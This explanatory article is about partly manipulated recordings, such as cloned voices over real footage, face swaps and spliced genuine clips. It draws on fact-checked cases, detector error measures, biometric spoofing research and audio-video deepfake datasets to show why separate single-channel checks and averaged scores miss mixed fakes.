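# Partial manipulation across modalities and the limits of single-channel checks

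## What a partly manipulated recording is

A partly manipulated recording mixes genuine material with material that someone has changed or replaced. The pictures may be real while the voice is a computer's imitation, or an interview may be authentic except for one invented sentence. A deepfake is a recording that AI software has made or altered to show something that never happened, and the word usually brings to mind a clip that is entirely false. Partly manipulated recordings are harder to detect because many tests look at only one part of a recording at a time, and that part may be real. Each source of evidence that an examiner inspects separately, such as the sound track or the pictures, is called a channel, and a test that relies on only one of them is a single-channel check.

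A video of Donald Trump that circulated in 2026 is a clear example of a partly manipulated recording. In it, the US president appears to tell the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, to "focus on the UK". *Another AI-generated video of Donald Trump criticising Keir Starmer circulates online*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, traces the opening pictures to 27 January 2026, when Trump was talking to reporters about the investigation into the shooting of Alex Pretti by federal agents in Minneapolis. Where the viral version has him say that he is watching Starmer from across the Atlantic, he actually said that he was going to Iowa. His mouth does not match the new words. The voice lacks the pauses of natural speech, and loud looped music plays under it, which Dominic Lees, who studies generative AI at the University of Reading, describes as a common way of hiding flaws in synthetic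 sound. Someone who watched the opening seconds without sound would find nothing wrong with them.

The method was already in use in early 2023. In a news report of 25 January 2023, Joe Biden talked about tanks. Within weeks, a doctored version used an AI-generated voice to turn his remarks into an attack on transgender people. It drew hundreds of thousands of views, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (2023).

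### What the tools change and what they leave alone

Voice cloning fakes a person's speech without changing the picture. Software identifies the patterns in a sample of the person's speech and reproduces them, as Full Fact's *Clip of Pope Leo XIV addressing Burkina Faso leader is fake* explains, and the forger can then type a script for the clone to read. Fifteen seconds of speech can be enough, according to Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College who analyses deepfakes, in WNYC's *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?*. The software generates the words, the rhythm and the acoustic setting, if there is one. Lees noticed that the fake Pope's voice lacked the room sound that a microphone picks up when recording a living speaker.

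Voice conversion needs a real person speaking. The program changes whose voice it is but keeps the words and their timing. Raza, Hafez and colleagues (2026), in *MOZAIC*, used a converter called Seed-VC in this way to build a test collection of audio-video deepfakes. They contrast it with the text-to-speech in earlier collections, which changes the timing of the speech. When a cloned voice is laid over old footage, the lips don't match the speech, as happened with Trump's. Converting the voice already on the footage keeps every syllable in time with the lips.

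Lip re-synchronisation software redraws the mouth to fit a new sound track and leaves the eyes, hands and background as the camera recorded them. In March 2024 AFP, the French news agency, asked Farid about a video of Biden made this way. He found that it had a synthetic mouth moving in time with a synthetic voice. The underlying footage seems to come from remarks Biden made that February. According to Lees, poor re-synchronisation often blurs the teeth.

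A face swap puts one person's features on another person's head. FaceFusion, the program that Raza and colleagues used, replaces the inner face and keeps the rest of the original frame, including the body, gestures and furniture. In November 2026, a face-swapped clip circulated that appeared to show the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez with her bare feet on a desk. The feet and the desk were real, but they came from an older clip of an adult-content creator, which Lead Stories identified in *FAKE AOC Bare Feet On Desk Video Is AI Faceswap* (2026).

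Whole-frame generation redraws the entire picture, including the background, but the result can still include real material. Raza and colleagues used two versions of a generator called Wan2.2. One animates a still image of a person to match recorded speech. The other transfers a filmed person's movements to the still image. The voice in the first case can be genuine, and the gestures in the second can come from a real person other than the one on screen.

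### Five ways to mix

A modality is a kind of signal, such as sound, moving pictures, still images or text. A stream is one modality's track within a recording, such as the audio track of a video file. A component is one source within a stream, such as the speech in an audio track or the traffic behind it. Partial manipulation means changing or replacing some parts of a recording while leaving others genuine. The changed part can be a stream, a component, a stretch of time or a patch of the image. A fifth form combines parts that are all genuine.

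The Trump clip is a mixture by stream, with a real picture and a false voice. A clip can also combine a false picture with real sound. In October 2026, people shared a "leaked" video of an argument between FlyDubai pilots. A detection tool rated the video 95.8% likely to be AI-generated. Lead Stories' *FAKE 'Leaked Video' Of FlyDubai Pilot Argument Is AI-Generated* (2026) established that the sound came from a 2017 road-rage clip.

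A recording can be mixed by time, with some seconds false and the rest true. In March 2025, someone added a new ending to a genuine BBC report on the Oval Office meeting between Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. In it, the correspondent, James Waterhouse, appears to swear, supposedly because the BBC had forgotten to cut his feed. The original has no such audio, according to Check Your Fact's *BBC Clip Is AI Dubbed* (2025), and Waterhouse pointed people to it. Siwei Lyu, who directs a media forensics laboratory at the University at Buffalo, told AFP there was about a 90% chance that AI had generated the edited portion, according to Galgano's *Altered BBC broadcast on Zelensky, using expletive, circulates online*. In a video of an Indian general, a forensic tool found signs of manipulation starting 27.5 seconds in, according to Dawn's *Viral video does not show Indian army chief*.

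Sometimes the genuine part of a recording makes the false part more believable. *This isn’t leaked audio of Donald Trump talking about Epstein and Venezuela* (Briceño, 2026) examines a clip that opens with AI-made audio of Trump shouting at advisers. A real recording follows, in which he explains that he is hoarse from shouting, but he was talking about trade talks.

A single component can change too. In May 2026 someone added the sound of flatulence to footage of Trump's return to the White House after a Memorial Day ceremony. Lead Stories' *Edited audio has fart sounds not in original video* (2026) reports that the genuine audio has a mechanical hum, a singing bird, distant sirens and a muffled voice calling. The same kind of edit could add a gunshot or a booing crowd.

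The Ocasio-Cortez face swap mixes genuine and altered regions within the picture, and a still image can do the same. A picture that circulated in September 2026 shows Alice Weidel, leader of the German party AfD, with a microphone's shadow on her upper lip that looks like a moustache. Lead Stories' *ALTERED Image Shows Shadow Mustache On AfD Leader Alice Weidel* (2026) reports that the original photograph, from 2016, has the microphone but no shadow.

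A recording can be manipulated by combining only genuine parts. In October 2026, a viral video spliced together pieces of a real speech by Barack Obama in a way that changed its meaning, as Full Fact's *Viral clip edited to misrepresent Obama’s views on democratic ideals* (2026) reports. When whole channels are each genuine but their combination is false, the manipulation is called semantic mismatch. An example would be real footage of one event paired with real sound from another.

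Actual clips often use several forms at once. In June 2026, a TikTok video appeared to show the actor Dwayne Johnson refusing an invitation to a fight night at the White House. Thompson (2026), in *Fake Audio NOT Dwayne Johnson's Voice Publicly Declining Invitation To White House*, reports that his lips move in time with a cloned voice for about four seconds, in footage from a 2024 interview, before the voice continues over other footage. Fake monologues by the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel are similar. They show him for about ten seconds and then switch to news pictures, the journalist Jed Rosenzweig told the US radio network NPR in a story carried by WNYC. Presumably the opening seconds convince viewers, and the forger then no longer has to match lip movements to the voice.

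### The four-way label

Researchers who build test collections often sort clips only by whether the picture is real and whether the sound is real. This sorting, called the four-way label, gives four groups. Two more cases fill the remaining groups, where both streams are fake or both are real. Full Fact's *Fake video of woman complaining about church bells was made with AI* (2026) covers a video in which a wholly AI-generated woman demands that churches stop ringing their bells on Sunday mornings. Lead Stories' *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026) covers a real video of the actor Mel Gibson criticising California's governor and the mayor of Los Angeles, which users on X had called fake in an attached note.

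| | Real sound | Fake sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Real picture** | Both real: Gibson on the governor and the mayor | Only the sound fake: Trump on Starmer |
| **Fake picture** | Only the picture fake: the FlyDubai pilots | Both fake: the woman and the church bells |

This labelling is coarse. A ten-minute interview with one false word gets the same label as a clip with a cloned voice throughout, and the Obama splice would probably be labelled "both real". The labels also depend on how "real" is defined. Raza and colleagues ran genuine voices through a vocoder, which is software that rebuilds a sound wave from a compact description of it, and still counted the result as real because the speaker's identity survived. They did this because their fake voices also carried vocoder traces, and a detector could otherwise have scored well by detecting those traces alone.

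Some real cases are also hard to classify. In a March 2026 video, General Upendra Dwivedi, India's army chief, appeared to admit that India had told Israel where to find the IRIS Dena, an Iranian frigate that a US submarine had just sunk. Alt News' *Viral clip of army chief Upendra Dwivedi* established that the pictures match a 21-minute interview of 7 March in which he never mentions the sinking. *Video Of COAS Admitting That India Leaked IRIS Dena's Location* (Alphonso, 2026) reports that a voice detector gave the sound an authenticity score of 1 out of 100.

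Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani outlet, concluded that someone had laid synthetic audio over genuine footage, which would make the clip "only the sound fake". But in the outlet's own tests, a program that looks for warping around faces rated the video 99.9% fake, and one that looks for re-synchronised lips rated it 100% fake. If those ratings are right, the forger redrew the mouth and the clip belongs under "both fake". If they are false alarms, perhaps caused by recompression of the video, the outlet's conclusion stands. It is hard to tell which without comparing the clip with the interview frame by frame.

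### Hard cases

Everyday edits are harder to classify than outright forgeries. In translated dubbing, for example, software translates a speaker's words, speaks them in a clone of the speaker's voice, and adjusts the lips to match. The occasion and most of the picture are genuine, and so is the message if the translation is faithful. The recording is still partly manipulated, because the voice and mouth are synthetic. A viewer who does not know this will think the speaker knows the language, which is false but usually harmless.

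The harm in a dubbed video comes from the replaced words. In August 2026, an Instagram video appeared to show a migrant saying in English that he wanted "my money and my free house". Malashenko (2026), in *FAKE Video REPLACED African Migrant's Original Words*, found the man in Associated Press footage from Tunis, published in February 2024. The man, Ahmed from Sudan, was saying in Arabic that migrants like him needed safety because they were fleeing from war. The Associated Press had translated him faithfully into English. A faithful dub and the malicious one could be made with the same software and carry the same traces, and only someone who compared them with the Arabic could tell them apart. Some fakes are easier to identify, such as a clip from the 2026 war with Iran that used a real image of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and had him speaking Farsi, which he does not speak,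 as Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* points out.

Noise removal keeps the speech and removes the background component. The recording then seems to come from a quieter place than it did, which rarely bothers anyone. Some programs also rebuild the speech as they clean it, which makes the result similar to the vocoded voices that Raza and colleagues count as real. Noise removal fits the definition of manipulation by component, though it is nearly always innocent. But a filter that removes the hum from the White House footage might well remove the distant sirens too, and in some recordings the siren is the most important sound.

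An AI sharpener leaves the people in a real photograph and their positions unchanged, but it invents some of the fine detail. Where the camera recorded a blur, the program fills in texture that would be plausible in a photograph of that kind, and the viewer assumes the camera captured it. This is harmless in a holiday picture, but in a picture of a number plate or a face in a crowd, the added detail is a guess that looks like evidence. The case is awkward for the definition because the sharpener works on the whole image. Partly invented detail overlaps the genuine large shapes, so nobody can mark off an altered region.

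In another example, someone slowed a real speech by Kamala Harris, the former US vice-president, by about 20%, according to MEAWW's *Was Kamala Harris' 'joyful warrior' speech edited*. At that speed, a ten-second sentence lasts 12.5 seconds, but her words and their order are unchanged. One post that presented her as drunk had close to 3 million views. The edit slows the whole clip evenly, so this is not strictly *partial* manipulation, but it belongs with the other examples because a search for synthetic material would find nothing.

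A false caption can mislead viewers without any change to the recording. On 2 March 2026, a TikTok post carried Amharic text across the picture saying that Iran had hit the American embassy in Addis Ababa with a missile. Fikru Gemta (2026), in *Blaze from 2025 misrepresented as Iranian strike on US embassy*, identified the footage as a building fire in another city, Harar, more than a year earlier. The fire was real, but the post misrepresented its place, date and cause. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on whether "the recording" means the video alone or the whole post. Nobody manipulated the video itself, but in the whole post the text is another stream, and the falsehood lies in pairing it with the video. The second reading seems more useful, since people see the whole post.

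A caption can also be part of the manipulation, as a case from Ethiopia shows. AFP's *Doctored video misidentifies US senator and fabricates praise for Ethiopian leader* describes genuine footage of Senator Ted Budd with a cloned voice that praises Ethiopia's prime minister and a caption that names a different senator, John Thune. A four-way label would cover the cloned voice but not the wrong name in the caption.

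### Synthetic is one thing, deceptive another

"Synthetic" describes how a recording was made, while "deceptive" describes what it leads people to believe. The Harar video is deceptive but not synthetic, so a legal duty to label AI-made media would not cover it. The same duty would not have covered a 2023 video of Harris that combined genuine footage with absurd words spoken by a human impressionist, and a detector of AI speech would have been right to find none in it. Full Fact's *Viral video of Kamala Harris uses impressionist’s audio* tracked down the impressionist's performance.

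An AI-generated video can also become deceptive when it loses its label. On 16 October 2026, someone posted an AI-generated video of the philanthropist Susan Dell dancing at a party, with disclaimers that said it was AI. Twelve days later, an account on X reposted it without the disclaimers and claimed "this isn't AI", as Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of Susan Dell Dancing Was AI-Generated* (2026) documents.

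It is hard to say how often synthetic media is also deceptive. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, written with the University of Westminster, covers 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that people in Britain saw between January 2025 and March 2026. It judges 94 of them (83.9%) substantively false or misleading and the other 18 only narrowly inaccurate. The researchers chose these items because they were misinformation, so the figure doesn't measure what share of all synthetic media deceives people. Even among these false items, though, some mislead very little. Full Fact also warned in June 2026 that misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026). If that is right, even a perfect detector of synthetic material would miss most deception.

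### Counting a detector's mistakes

Fact-checkers often quote percentages, such as the 95.8% for the FlyDubai pilots. Each percentage is one program's score for one clip, not the program's error rate. Measuring the error rate requires a large set of clips whose status is already known.

Suppose a laboratory runs a detector on 200 fake clips and 1,000 genuine ones. The detector scores each clip, and the laboratory chooses a threshold above which it calls a clip fake.

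| Threshold | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | Genuine clips flagged | Genuine clips passed | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 160 | 40 | 50 | 950 | 20% | 5% |
| Middle | 180 | 20 | 100 | 900 | 10% | 10% |
| Low | 190 | 10 | 250 | 750 | 5% | 25% |

The miss rate is the share of fakes that the check fails to flag, which at the high threshold is 40 out of 200, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. At the middle threshold, both rates are 10%, and this shared value is called the equal error rate, or EER. A lower EER is better.

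People often misread the false-alarm rate, which is the share of genuine clips that get flagged. At the high threshold it is only 5%, but 50 of the 210 clips the laboratory flags are genuine, so nearly a quarter of its flags are wrong. That proportion would be higher if fewer of the clips tested were fake. The Gibson video is an example of a false alarm outside the laboratory, although people raised that one, and six detection tools rated the original recording real.

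The other common measure, AUC (for "area under the curve"), doesn't need a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake above a randomly chosen genuine item. Suppose three fakes score 90, 60 and 40, and three genuine clips score 70, 30 and 20. The fake scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of one fake and one genuine clip, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 78%. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

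Raza and colleagues checked whether the fakes in their collection could be identified from incidental properties such as file format or loudness. They trained very simple classifiers on those statistics alone, so a low AUC was the desired result. The AUC was 57% or less, not far from guessing, which suggests that the collection has few easy shortcuts of that kind. AUC measures only how well a detector ranks the clips, so a detector with a high AUC can still make many mistakes if its operator sets the threshold in the wrong place.

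## Why separate checks can miss a mixed fake

A detector with excellent error rates in the laboratory can still be useless against a mixed fake. Examiners may not check the channel the forger altered. A detector may pick up the alteration, but the genuine channels may outweigh it in the combined score. Or there may be no alteration to detect, because the forger only put together genuine material from different places.

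### Nobody examines the altered channel

In the video of Trump rebuking Starmer, the opening pictures are real and the voice is a clone. A detector that checks only pictures gets the same kind of input from those seconds as from genuine news video, so it flags clips like this exactly as often as genuine ones. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it catches 5% of the fakes in which only the sound is false. Lowering the threshold until it catches 25% of them also raises the false-alarm rate to 25%. Its AUC on such clips is 50%, however good it is at spotting fake faces.

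*A Robust Approach to Multimodal Deepfake Detection* (Salvi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that most detectors analyze only one modality. Picture detectors can therefore miss fake voices, and sound detectors can miss fake faces.

The exact equality depends on the genuine pictures in fakes resembling genuine pictures in general. Forgers often download news footage, add captions and compress the file again, and a picture detector may react to those changes. It would then flag more than 5% of the sound-only fakes, but it would also flag innocent reposts processed the same way.

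### The genuine channel outweighs the altered one

Running a separate detector on each stream produces two scores that still have to be combined into one verdict. Suppose the scores run from 0 for genuine to 1 for fake, and a newsroom flags any clip whose average is 0.5 or more. A clip with a cloned voice over real footage scores 0.9 for sound and 0.05 for picture. The average is 0.475, so the clip passes, even though both detectors were right. With that picture score, the newsroom would flag the clip only if the sound scored at least 0.95.

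Adding more genuine channels makes this worse. If the newsroom also scores the background noise and the captions, and each gets 0.05, the average falls to about 0.26. A majority vote among three detectors has the same weakness, since two passes outvote one flag. Averaging over time also lowers the score of a recording in which only a few seconds are fake.

Averaging makes sense for repeated measurements of one thing, such as two programs' scores for the same face, because their random errors partly cancel. But the face and the voice in a mixed fake are different things, and a correct score of 0.05 for the face has no bearing on whether the voice is real.

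A more sophisticated rule, which multiplies likelihood ratios, can fail in the same way. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a measurement is if the stream is fake than if it is genuine. Suppose that, in tests on equal numbers of real and fake streams, 90% of the sound tracks that score 0.9 are fake and 5% of the pictures that score 0.05 are fake. The ratios are then 9 for the sound and 1/19 for the picture. Their product is 9/19, or about 0.47, which favours "genuine" by roughly two to one.

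Multiplying the ratios is valid if the detectors' errors are independent, but it compares "both streams are fake" with "both streams are genuine", and this clip is neither. The "fake" hypothesis has to include clips with only one fake stream. The ratio is 9 if only the sound is fake, 1/19 if only the picture is fake, and 9/19 if both are. Suppose that 40% of fakes have only false sound, 40% only a false picture and 20% both. The weighted average of the three ratios is then about 3.7, so the same two scores now favour "fake".

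Another option is to combine the evidence earlier. In *AVTENet*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues built a detector from three networks, one for sound, one for pictures and one for the two together. They got better results by merging the networks' internal features before classifying the video than by majority voting, averaging the scores or another form of score fusion.

### What it costs to flag on either score

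Salvi and colleagues count a video as fake when at least one of its two streams is fake. Flagging a clip when either detector fires fits this definition. This rule prevents the genuine stream from outweighing the altered one, but it adds one detector's false alarms to the other's.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 clips are fake. Of those, 40 have only a false picture, 40 have only false sound, and 20 have both. Each detector catches 90% of the alterations in its own stream and wrongly flags 5% of genuine streams, and their errors are independent.

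| Rule | Fakes caught, of 100 | Genuine clips flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture detector alone | 56 | 495 | 10% |
| Flag if either detector fires | 92 | 965 | 9% |
| Flag only if both fire | 20 | 25 | 44% |

The picture detector alone catches 54 of the 60 clips with a false picture. It also flags 2 of the 40 with only false sound, by luck. The "either" rule misses a picture-only fake when the picture detector misses it (10%) and the sound detector raises no false alarm (95%). That happens 9.5% of the time, so the rule catches about 36 of the 40 picture-only fakes. It also catches about 36 of the 40 sound-only fakes and nearly all of the 20 with both streams false. A genuine clip passes both detectors 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so the rule's false alarm rate is 9.75%.

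Compared with the picture detector alone, the "either" rule catches 36 more fakes and raises 470 more false alarms, or about 13 for each extra fake caught. That may be worthwhile if a flag means a fact-checker takes a second look, but not if it means a platform deletes the clip. The "both" rule raises few false alarms but misses almost every mixed fake, so it's a poor choice for catching them.

The laboratory can avoid the extra false alarms by setting stricter thresholds. If each detector wrongly flags about 2.5% of genuine streams instead of 5%, the "either" rule is back to 495 false alarms. Each detector will then catch fewer fakes, but even if each caught only half of the alterations in its own stream, the pair would still find 56 of the 100 fakes, as many as the picture detector did alone.

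Independence is the weakest assumption here, because a badly compressed file might well set off both detectors. If their false alarms always fell on the same clips, the "either" rule would flag only 495 genuine clips, and the "both" rule would flag the same 495 instead of 25. False alarms also increase with the number of checks. Ten independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would together flag 40% of genuine clips.

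### Biometric systems and the faking of one trait

Engineers encountered a version of this problem in biometric systems, which recognise people by bodily traits. A system that checks both face and fingerprint gives each a match score, combines the scores, and admits the person if the result is above a threshold. Many researchers believed that an impostor would have to fake both traits to get in. That belief rested on intuition, according to Akhtar's (2012) doctoral thesis from the University of Cagliari, *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks*.

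An impostor might present a fake of the victim's face together with his own finger. The finger's low score should keep him out, but the fake face raises no alarm and may outweigh it. In the same way, the genuine picture in a mixed clip may outweigh a channel that does raise an alarm.

Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju (2009), in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, examined what happens when someone successfully spoofs (fakes) one trait, and proposed two fusion rules to make this harder. A companion paper in Portuguese, *Uma Nova Abordagem Robusta de Fusão Biométrica* (Ling, Rodrigues and Lee, 2009), describes such an experiment. The researchers randomly paired faces from one public collection with fingerprints from another to make "virtual" people, used 40 of them to train the fusion rules and 60 to test them, and repeated this ten times. To simulate a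 perfect fake face, they gave the system a genuine image of the victim's face and an impostor's fingerprint.

They set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary impostors, who fake nothing, would get in. The standard likelihood-ratio rule let in 42.99% of the impostors with a perfect fake face. Their two new rules cut this to 4.33% and 4.71%. One is an extended likelihood ratio that accounts for one trait possibly being fake, much like the weighted average of three ratios above. The other uses fuzzy logic, a way of turning rules of thumb into calculations.

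The extended rule needs numbers that nobody can measure in advance. Ling and colleagues set them by hand from experience, assuming that 1% of impostors attempt a spoof and that a fingerprint is harder to fake than a face.

Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010), in *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, argued that combining traits may even weaken security, because it gives an intruder more places to attack. Johnson, Tan and Schuckers (2010), in *Multimodal fusion vulnerability to non-zero effort (spoof) imposters*, used match scores for face, iris and fingerprint to study cases where an impostor spoofs some of the three but not all. According to Akhtar, they counted accepted spoofs as a separate error rate and suggested setting the threshold where that rate equals the rate at which the system rejects genuine users. An operator who tunes a system only against ordinary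 impostors does not measure the error rate for spoofs.

These results came mostly from simulation. Instead of making fake fingers or faces, the researchers used genuine users' match scores as the scores a fake would get, which assumes a perfect copy. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) tested that assumption on actual fakes in *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*. They confirmed that one spoofed trait can be enough to fool a system, but found that the assumption can be too pessimistic.

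Akhtar's thesis, from the same laboratory, shows how much less successful physical fakes can be than simulated perfect copies. The fake fingers were cast from moulds that volunteers had made with their own fingers, and the fake faces were photographs on a laptop screen. With the likelihood-ratio rule and a threshold that admitted 1% of ordinary impostors, an impostor using a latex finger and their own face was accepted 64.94% of the time, compared with the 95.22% predicted by simulating a perfect copy. For silicone fingers, tested with a different set of faces, the acceptance rate was 21.32%, compared with a predicted 96.82%.

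In Akhtar's latex test, only 1.22% of impostors who faked the face alone got in, and even a perfect copy of the face would have raised this to just 1.43%. Faking both traits worked 66.38% of the time, barely more than faking the finger alone. The face matcher was much less accurate than the fingerprint matcher, so the fusion rule presumably gave it little weight. In the experiment by Ling and colleagues, the face must have counted for far more. A fused system can therefore be almost as weak as the channel it weights most heavily, and attackers will look for that channel.

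Combining traits still helped somewhat. Akhtar's impostors had less success using silicone fingers and photographed faces together against the combined system than they did against a system that checked only the face or only the finger. A simulation study, *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011), also found that combined systems are generally but not always more robust than single-trait ones.

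The fullest reply to the early studies is by Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*. They model a fake's score as a blend:

fake score = α × genuine user's score + (1 − α) × ordinary impostor's score

A perfect copy has α = 1, and a worthless one has α = 0. The value of α varies between fakes, and its average depends mainly on how the attacker made them. The average was 0.08 for the worst fake fingers, 0.40 for the best, and 0.91 for photographs of faces taken under conditions similar to those of the check. So the early assumption was roughly right for good photographs of faces and badly wrong for fingers.

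Biggio and colleagues then tried ten fusion rules on newer fakes that had played no part in building the model. They set every threshold so that the system turned away 2% of genuine users. These are the results for six of the rules:

| Fusion rule | Ordinary impostors admitted | Admitted with a fake finger | Admitted with a fake face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 0.0% | 23.2% | 15.3% |
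| Product of the scores | 0.0% | 23.4% | 4.9% |
| Lower of the two scores | 3.8% | 53.5% | 9.3% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0% | 37.8% | 3.1% |
| Extended likelihood ratio | 0.4% | 49.8% | 4.0% |
| Classifier trained on simulated good fakes | 0.0% | 17.9% | 19.1% |

The extended likelihood ratio was meant as a defence, but it did worse than the ordinary one against both kinds of fake. It is designed for perfect copies, and these fakes were imperfect. Akhtar got a similar result with latex fingers, where the extended ratio admitted 64.68%, almost exactly as many as the ordinary one.

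The result for the lower of the two scores matters most for mixed recordings. This rule admits a person only if both scores are high enough, just as a clip might pass only if neither detector flags it. It was the worst rule against fake fingers, although one would expect it to be the safest. Genuine users with a smudged finger or a badly lit face fail it, so the designers had to lower the threshold a long way to keep those rejections to 2%. More than half of the impostors with a fake finger could then pass using their own faces.

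This shows that the "either" rule needs testing at a fixed false-alarm rate, because its advantage can disappear once its extra false alarms are taken into account. It doesn't show that the rule is bad in general. Biggio and colleagues tested a version with one threshold for both traits, although the fingerprint matcher was more accurate, and separate thresholds might have done better. The results also varied a great deal between runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

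### Every channel is genuine and only the pairing is false

Changing the threshold or fusion rule won't help a detector of synthetic material catch a fake made entirely from genuine recordings. If someone lays genuine sound recorded at night over genuine video filmed by day, a detector that finds no trace of AI in either is correct.

Even a perfect description of one channel can be useless for detecting a false pairing, as a simple model shows. One bit describes the picture, with 0 for day and 1 for night, and a second bit describes the sound in the same way. Day and night are equally common. The two bits match in a genuine clip and differ in a false pairing.

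| Picture | Sound | Share of honest clips | Share of false pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (day) | 0 (day) | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 (day) | 1 (night) | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 (night) | 0 (day) | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 (night) | 1 (night) | 1/2 | 0 |

Suppose a test uses only the picture bit and flags a share *a* of the day pictures and a share *b* of the night pictures. Half of the honest clips have day pictures and half have night pictures, so the false-alarm rate is (*a* + *b*)/2. The false pairings are split the same way, so the detection rate is also (*a* + *b*)/2. The two rates are equal for any *a* and *b*, so no test of the picture alone can beat chance. The same argument applies to the sound. But a test that compares the two bits can catch every false pairing with no false alarms.

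The general version uses a quantity called total variation distance, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that an honest clip gives the reading *x*, and let *Q*(*x*) be the probability that a false one does. The distance is half the sum of the differences, over all possible readings:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no readings in common. It also equals the largest gap between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any set of readings. A test amounts to choosing a set of readings to flag. Its false-alarm rate is the probability of that set under *P*, and its detection rate is the probability of the same set under *Q*. So for every test,

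detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*)

The same limit applies to randomized tests, because they are averages of deterministic tests. If half of the clips are genuine, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2.

The distance is 0 for the picture bit alone and for the sound bit alone, but 1 for the two bits together. The bound also applies to a picture detector facing a cloned voice, because the pictures in those fakes have the same distribution as genuine pictures. More computing power or training data can't overcome the bound, because it limits what anyone could learn from that channel.

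Real channels will rarely have a distance of exactly 0. For instance, forgers may prefer dramatic pictures. If 60% of the false pairings used night pictures, against 50% of honest clips, the distance would be 0.1. A test that flagged every night picture would flag 60% of the false pairings and 50% of the honest clips, and no other test of the picture bit could produce a larger difference between the two rates. The test would be detecting forgers' preference for night pictures without checking whether the sound belongs to the picture.

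### What the separate checks report

Separate checks can expose a false pairing if someone combines the right outputs. Suppose one program reports the picture bit and another reports the sound bit. Neither output is useful alone. If an editor flags every clip in which either bit is 1, she catches all the false pairings, since each contains exactly one 1, but she also flags the half of the honest clips that have night in both channels. That is already far better than chance. If she instead flags the clips in which the bits differ, she makes no mistakes.

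This works because the outputs describe content. If each program instead reported only whether it found traces of synthesis, the pair of outputs would have the same distribution for an honest clip as for a false pairing of genuine material, since neither contains synthesized material. The distance between the two distributions would be 0, so no way of combining the outputs could help. In the example with 10,000 clips, the "either" rule would flag about 10% of such pairings, the same as its false-alarm rate on honest clips.

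In practice, a synthesis score may incidentally carry a little information about content. For example, night footage is grainy, so if grain raises a picture detector's scores, a high score makes it slightly more likely that the scene was dark. An operator could use this, but it would be simpler to have a program report directly whether the scene was dark.

Mongelli, Maiano and Amerini (2024) observe in *CMDD* that an ensemble of separate sound and picture models leaves this gap open, because it considers the two streams independently and does not analyse how they relate. To catch a false pairing, a newsroom needs to identify what each channel shows, such as the time of day, the place or the words the lips are forming, and check whether those details agree.

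## One genuine stream and one synthetic stream

When a cloned voice plays over real footage, the audio track contains synthetic material that a detector analyzing both streams could find. Testing whether detectors find it requires a dataset that labels which stream in each clip is fake, and researchers had no good one until 2021.

### From one label per clip to four

In 2020, Amazon Web Services, Facebook, Microsoft and several academics released 128,154 videos for the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition to build detectors. Khalid, Kim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluation of an Audio-Video Multimodal Deepfake Dataset using Unimodal and Multimodal Detectors* that each clip had a single label, which was "fake" if either the audio or the video stream was fake. The label did not identify the altered stream. In some clips, the only change was that another person's genuine voice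 replaced the original. A detector's score would not have shown whether it had ignored the audio completely.

The same laboratory, at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, released FakeAVCeleb in 2021 with a separate label for each stream. Raza and colleagues credit the dataset with introducing the four-way label. It starts from 500 real YouTube videos of celebrities. Boldisor, Smeu and colleagues count about 19,500 fakes based on these videos in *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning* (2024). Both streams are fake in 10,000 of them, only the picture in 9,000 and only the sound in 500.

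There are so few voice-only fakes that a detector can fail on all of them and still get a high score. Suppose a picture-only detector ranks every altered picture above every real one and guesses at random on the 500 voice-only fakes. Its AUC is (19,000 × 1 + 500 × 0.5) / 19,500, or 98.7%. Accuracy is just as easy to inflate, since a detector that calls every clip in the collection fake would be right 97.5% of the time.

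In the first test on FakeAVCeleb, Khalid and colleagues avoided that imbalance by using equal numbers of real and fake clips. They trained five image-recognition networks on 360 of each, once on the frames and once on the sound, which they converted into images of its frequency content. They also paired the networks into ensembles, with one network per stream, and tried three joint models that take in both streams. The test set had 70 real and 70 fake clips and included all three kinds of fake.

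| Detector | Best accuracy | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures only | 81% | 43% |
| Sound only | 76% | 50% |
| Ensemble of two separate networks | 78% | 44% |
| Joint model | 67% | 50% |

Khalid and colleagues concluded that ensembles did best and joint models worst. Their figures support only the second claim, because the best picture-only network beat the best ensemble. With so few test clips, a three-point gap could easily be chance.

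The researchers could not find a joint deepfake detector to test, so they adapted a classifier of food recipes, a program that predicts a film's genre from its poster, and a detector of spoofed faces. The recipe classifier labeled every clip as fake. This is weak evidence against joint detection in general, but it shows that feeding two streams into one network does not ensure that the network uses them well.

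### The same clip in four versions

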